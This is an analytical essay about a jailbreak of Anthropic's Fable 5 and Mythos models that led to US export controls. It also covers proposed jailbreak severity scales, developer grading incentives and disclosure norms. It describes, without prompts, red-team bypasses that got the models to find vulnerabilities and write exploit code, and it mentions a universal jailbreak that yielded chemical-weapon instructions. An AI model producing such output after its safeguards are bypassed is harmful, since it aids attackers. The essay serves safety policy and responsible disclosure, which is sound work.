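The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The order fit the danger poorly, since under its terms an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. But officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would go "back into general release".

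Anthropic fixed the problem in the sense that its new classifier nearly always blocks Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported kind of request and doesn't change the model's abilities. If a request gets past the classifier, Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

The settlement also came with conditions. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. By then, the government had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

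### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody seems to dispute that Amazon's researchers got a list of vulnerabilities and code to exploit one of them. People disagree about how much that would help an attacker, and nearly everyone who has given an opinion has a stake in the answer.

The government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. Another official said that other companies' models posed no such threat because they did not exceed the level that Mythos had set. The administration had long been in dispute with Anthropic over how the company's models may be used, and it had reason to defend such a drastic step.

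Amazon said little in public. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by raising the alarm, which is some reason to take its concern seriously. It also sells cloud services to governments, which would expect it to pass on a warning.

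Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" on 12 June and, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, described the suspension as a misunderstanding. It mainly argued that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same things. Anthropic had the most to lose and was reportedly considering a stock market listing. But it named the models it had compared, so anyone with Amazon's report can check the claim.

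Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, did read the report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her opinion is the most informed one from outside, but she got the report from Anthropic, which could choose who saw it. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also considers the jailbreak minor at most, but admits that it knows little about the specifics.

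Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested both the original and repaired safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' opinion, but if accurate it would be striking, because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, with which Anthropic negotiated the models' return.

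The evidence favours Anthropic on how much this particular bypass would help an attacker. The company offered a comparison with other models, and the officials Axios quotes did not.

Officials may instead have worried that a small bypass two days after launch could be a sign of a larger one to follow, and the underlying model was unusually good at cyberattacks. Anthropic would reply that its wide safety margin exists to absorb small bypasses. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July supports this somewhat, although its attacks were basic and it presumably tested the version with the extra classifier. Even if Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor, officials could still have had reasonable grounds to ask for a pause while they checked.

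A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. Whatever those notices contained, the two sides evidently still had no shared idea of what a minor failure would look like or what should happen after one.

### Two severity scales

Anthropic's answer was a common scale. In early July it published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four scores:

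- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak could give expert hackers valuable help but require such careful prompting that few of them could use it. Capability gain is also lower when the output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to tell which two.

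The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), an example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and an example of CJS-0 is a harmless demonstration that anyone could find in common tutorials.

Each CJS level should represent several times as much danger as the one below. If each step multiplied the harm by five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would matter as much as 125 at CJS-1. A company that announced it had fixed 99% of reported jailbreaks could then have left most of the danger in place, if the remaining 1% were the most severe.

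On 9 or 10 November, news outlets reported that the Frontier Model Forum had published version 1.0 of a similar framework, also for cybersecurity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Four similar ones, each scored from 0 to 3 |
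| Combining the scores | Add all four, then convert the total to a level from 0 to 4 | Combine severity with likelihood |
| Special role of capability gain | A score of zero ends the grading at CJS-0 | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the result |
| Status | Early draft, with feedback invited | Open for comment until 21 December |

The Forum's floor and ceiling address a weakness of simply adding up scores. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three factors, for a total of 10, while another scores 3 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others, for a total of 9. Addition ranks the first one higher, although it gives attackers only slightly more capability than they already had. A ceiling based on capability gain prevents a widely known jailbreak of little value from outranking one that makes experts much more dangerous. The floor keeps a very powerful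 jailbreak from getting a low rating just because it is obscure.

Anthropic's draft relies more on judgement for such cases. Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed weakness.

It is unclear how much either scale would have helped in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass produced nothing that other models couldn't, so it would have scored zero for capability gain and rated CJS-0. An official who believed that the bypass exposed abilities unique to Mythos would have given it a high score for capability gain. With the scale, both sides would at least have known to check whether other models could produce the same results. A neutral tester with Amazon's report and a few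 other models could probably have done that within days.

Neither scale measures how likely someone is to find a worse jailbreak. To judge that, an official needs test results, such as how many hours skilled attackers spent and what they found.

### Why a score can fall without a repair

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to discover the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because every security scanner detects it. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the rating falls from severe to CJS-0.

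This makes sense if the question is how much danger one jailbreak adds to the world today, but it makes a score nearly useless without a date. A score can also rise, because a technique scores zero for discoverability while it is secret and the maximum once it is public.

But a moving baseline has the same flaw as judging each release by what other models already allow. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, each with a known jailbreak, and an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 5% with any of the three. Each jailbreak scores zero for capability gain because the attacker could use another model, yet fixing all three would cut the attacker's success rate from 5% to 1%.

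A jailbreak's score depends heavily on what counts as an available tool. Anthropic's draft includes weaker AI models, but it's unclear whether a model that refuses a request until someone jailbreaks it also counts. If it does, the company with the worst safeguards sets the baseline for everyone. The cheap universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 would then lower the scores of jailbreaks on competing models.

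A grader could avoid this by giving two scores, one measured against everything an attacker can use today and one against what an attacker could still use if every developer fixed the same weakness. The first would show how urgently a single developer should act, and the second would show a government what it could gain by making every developer act.

### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish, and have good reason to grade leniently. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Grades may also differ between companies, since one might treat a finding as top severity while another considers it minor.

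A published scale solves part of this, since outsiders can see the rules. But the developer still decides whether a jailbreak scores 1 or 2 for breadth. With four scores from 0 to 3, a grader who lowered each one by a point could reduce a total of 9 to 5. Anthropic's rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent this, because the leniency would already be in the scores.

The companies being graded also wrote the scales. Techzine describes Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry, and Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies know a great deal about jailbreaks, and a scale drafted without them would probably be worse. But a scale that gives so much weight to capability gain also suits a company that defended itself in June by saying other models could do the same thing.

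Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to include such cases in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once. They take the idea from the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports about AI systems to the center, though companies don't have to respond.

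Gleave also has an interest here, since he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would benefit from a larger role for outsiders. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal. Even so, the basic objection is sound, and it applies equally to governments. An agency that has just suspended a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether the jailbreak justified the suspension.

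Independent testing is a partial substitute. In December, Gray Swan's public tracker covered 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and Gray Swan says it publishes every result. The tracker doesn't grade individual jailbreaks, but readers can compare its results with what an AI developer says about itself.

### What a usable statement contains

A severity score describes only one failure, so people also need a description of the safeguard itself before any failure happens. The claim that a safeguard is "robust enough for a general release" contains almost nothing they can check. A usable statement should cover the harms the safeguard is meant to address, the attackers the developer had in mind, the testing, the known failures, the residual risk, the date, and what will happen if the safeguard fails.

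Leaving out any of these makes the others easy to misread. For example, a filter that stops nearly all requests for malware may do nothing about fraud.

To be fair to Anthropic, its launch claims went well beyond the vague phrase. It also gave the hours of testing and admitted that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. Here is how the phrase might have read at the end of July, with square brackets for what only the company could supply:

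> Anthropic intends Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block help with malware, sabotage and breaking into computer systems. They don't cover fraud that involves no malware. In July, outside testers tried 1,500 attacks that combined publicly documented techniques but didn't adapt them to the model's replies. Each attack failed on more than a quarter of the testers' harmful cyber requests. In June, researchers got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploits one. A new classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also increases how often harmless programming requests are blocked. Other jailbreaks probably exist, and some may be severe. Anthropic expects misuse of Fable 5 to cause between [number] and [number] serious cyberattacks a year that would not otherwise happen. If someone reports a jailbreak of the most severe kind, Anthropic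 will start adding protection as soon as it confirms the report. It will withdraw the model's cyber functions if [condition]. This statement describes the system on 31 July 2026 and expires when Anthropic changes the model or its classifiers.

The test results come from FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) explains that its attacks combine more than 60 publicly documented techniques. The rest comes from Anthropic's own posts. Anthropic's announcement of the model's return does not contain the information needed to fill either bracket.

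The hardest numbers to disclose are the ones a company doesn't know. An honest range for the expected number of attacks might run from nearly zero to dozens, and a company's lawyers would strongly object to publishing it. But leaving the range out doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and experiments suggest that people trust a source only slightly less when it gives a numerical range. A company that can't give any range could say so and explain why it released the model anyway.

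The condition for withdrawal is easier to supply because the company can decide it. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on one before 9 June, they could have argued on 12 June about whether it had been met, rather than about a 90-minute deadline.

A longer statement also has drawbacks. Many people won't read 200 words, and a company could hide a serious weakness in the third paragraph. The most important failure should therefore come near the top, and any short version should still state the residual risk, even if it omits the details of the tests.

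### Ministers, regulators and users

One statement can't serve everyone, because readers have different decisions to make.

A minister may have to decide within hours whether to suspend an AI model, usually without being able to judge the technical evidence. Suppose a jailbreak could lead to an attack that does $1 billion of damage, and suspending the model costs its users $20 million a day. If the jailbreak adds a 0.1% chance of such an attack each day, the expected harm from leaving the model available is $1 million a day, so suspending it does more harm than good. If the jailbreak adds a 5% chance each day, the expected harm is $50 million a day, and the minister should suspend the model. A minister told only that there is a "national security threat" can't tell which case applies.

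The added chance also depends on what else attackers can use, so the minister should ask what the jailbreak lets someone do today that they couldn't do yesterday. The minister should also ask how soon the developer can fix it and whether there is a narrower option, such as turning off only the cyber functions. For each answer, the minister should know who supplied it and what they stand to gain.

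A regulator has more time and expertise than the public, and its job is to check what companies claim. It needs the full test results, with and without each safeguard, and the reasons behind each severity score. It also needs access to the system so it can repeat the tests. Much of this would be unsafe to publish, but a company can share it with the regulator in confidence.

A regulator could require measures from a sample framework by METR, such as independent assessments before and after release, severity-based deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and regular reviews of whether the framework still works. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard listing attacks that any leading model should withstand. A regulator could reasonably demand an explanation from a company whose model failed to meet it.

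After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to let officials test its fixes. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Until such rules exist, a government will know more about companies that volunteer information, and it may treat them more harshly than competitors that disclose nothing.

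Most users need to know which legitimate requests the system may block, what happens when it does and how to report a mistake, but they don't need severity scores. Fable 5 provides some of this information by notifying users when it blocks a request. A user who gives an AI agent access to files or accounts also needs to know what the agent could damage if its safeguards fail.

Companies should also warn users that a system might become unavailable. On 12 June, businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work lost access to it in one evening, through no fault of their own. A warning gives customers a reason to keep a second model ready.

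People who never use the system may still be at risk from it. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the people who maintain that software need to know first, and a general announcement about AI safety won't help them.

### Openness and helping attackers

The usual argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of a failure helps people repeat it. This is clearly true of an unfixed jailbreak, so the exact prompts and the dangerous answers they produce should stay confidential. The answers should usually stay confidential even after the jailbreak is fixed.

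Much of the rest is safe to publish. A reasonable test is whether publishing a fact would save an attacker any work. Anthropic's list of blocked cyber activities is safe by this test, because an attacker could learn most of it by making a few requests. The number of hours that testers spent is also safe. A regulator should know if the filter is weakest in one particular language or if nobody reviews alerts at weekends, but publishing either fact would save an attacker work.

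Companies' rules are often stricter than this test requires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

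Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programmes differ more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risks. That is plausible, but biological information may also deserve more caution, because protecting people against a new disease takes longer than patching software.

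Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer researchers even less, because they exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that such programmes aren't the right solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

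A compromise from ordinary software security would suit most of these cases. The researcher tells the company about the flaw in private, waits, typically for a few months, while the company repairs it, and then may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers inform governments and other affected companies during the wait, but would let them describe a jailbreak only in general terms even after it ends.

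A time limit on secrecy matters because secrecy protects less as time passes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker independently discovers an unrepaired jailbreak. The chance that at least one attacker has found it is then 27% after three months and 72% after a year. Attackers do search for jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If a company hasn't repaired the flaw after a year, continued silence mainly keeps the information from customers and officials who could have used it to protect themselves.

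The compromise works poorly for open-weight models. A repair can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so researchers who waited for those copies to be fixed would stay silent indefinitely. They could instead tell governments and the likely victims first, give them time to prepare, and then announce that the weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it.

Even a general announcement can help attackers choose a target. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much easier to break than their competitors. But anyone could have found this out about Grok 4.5 for $58 without the leaderboard, while most customers and ministers had no practical way to do so.
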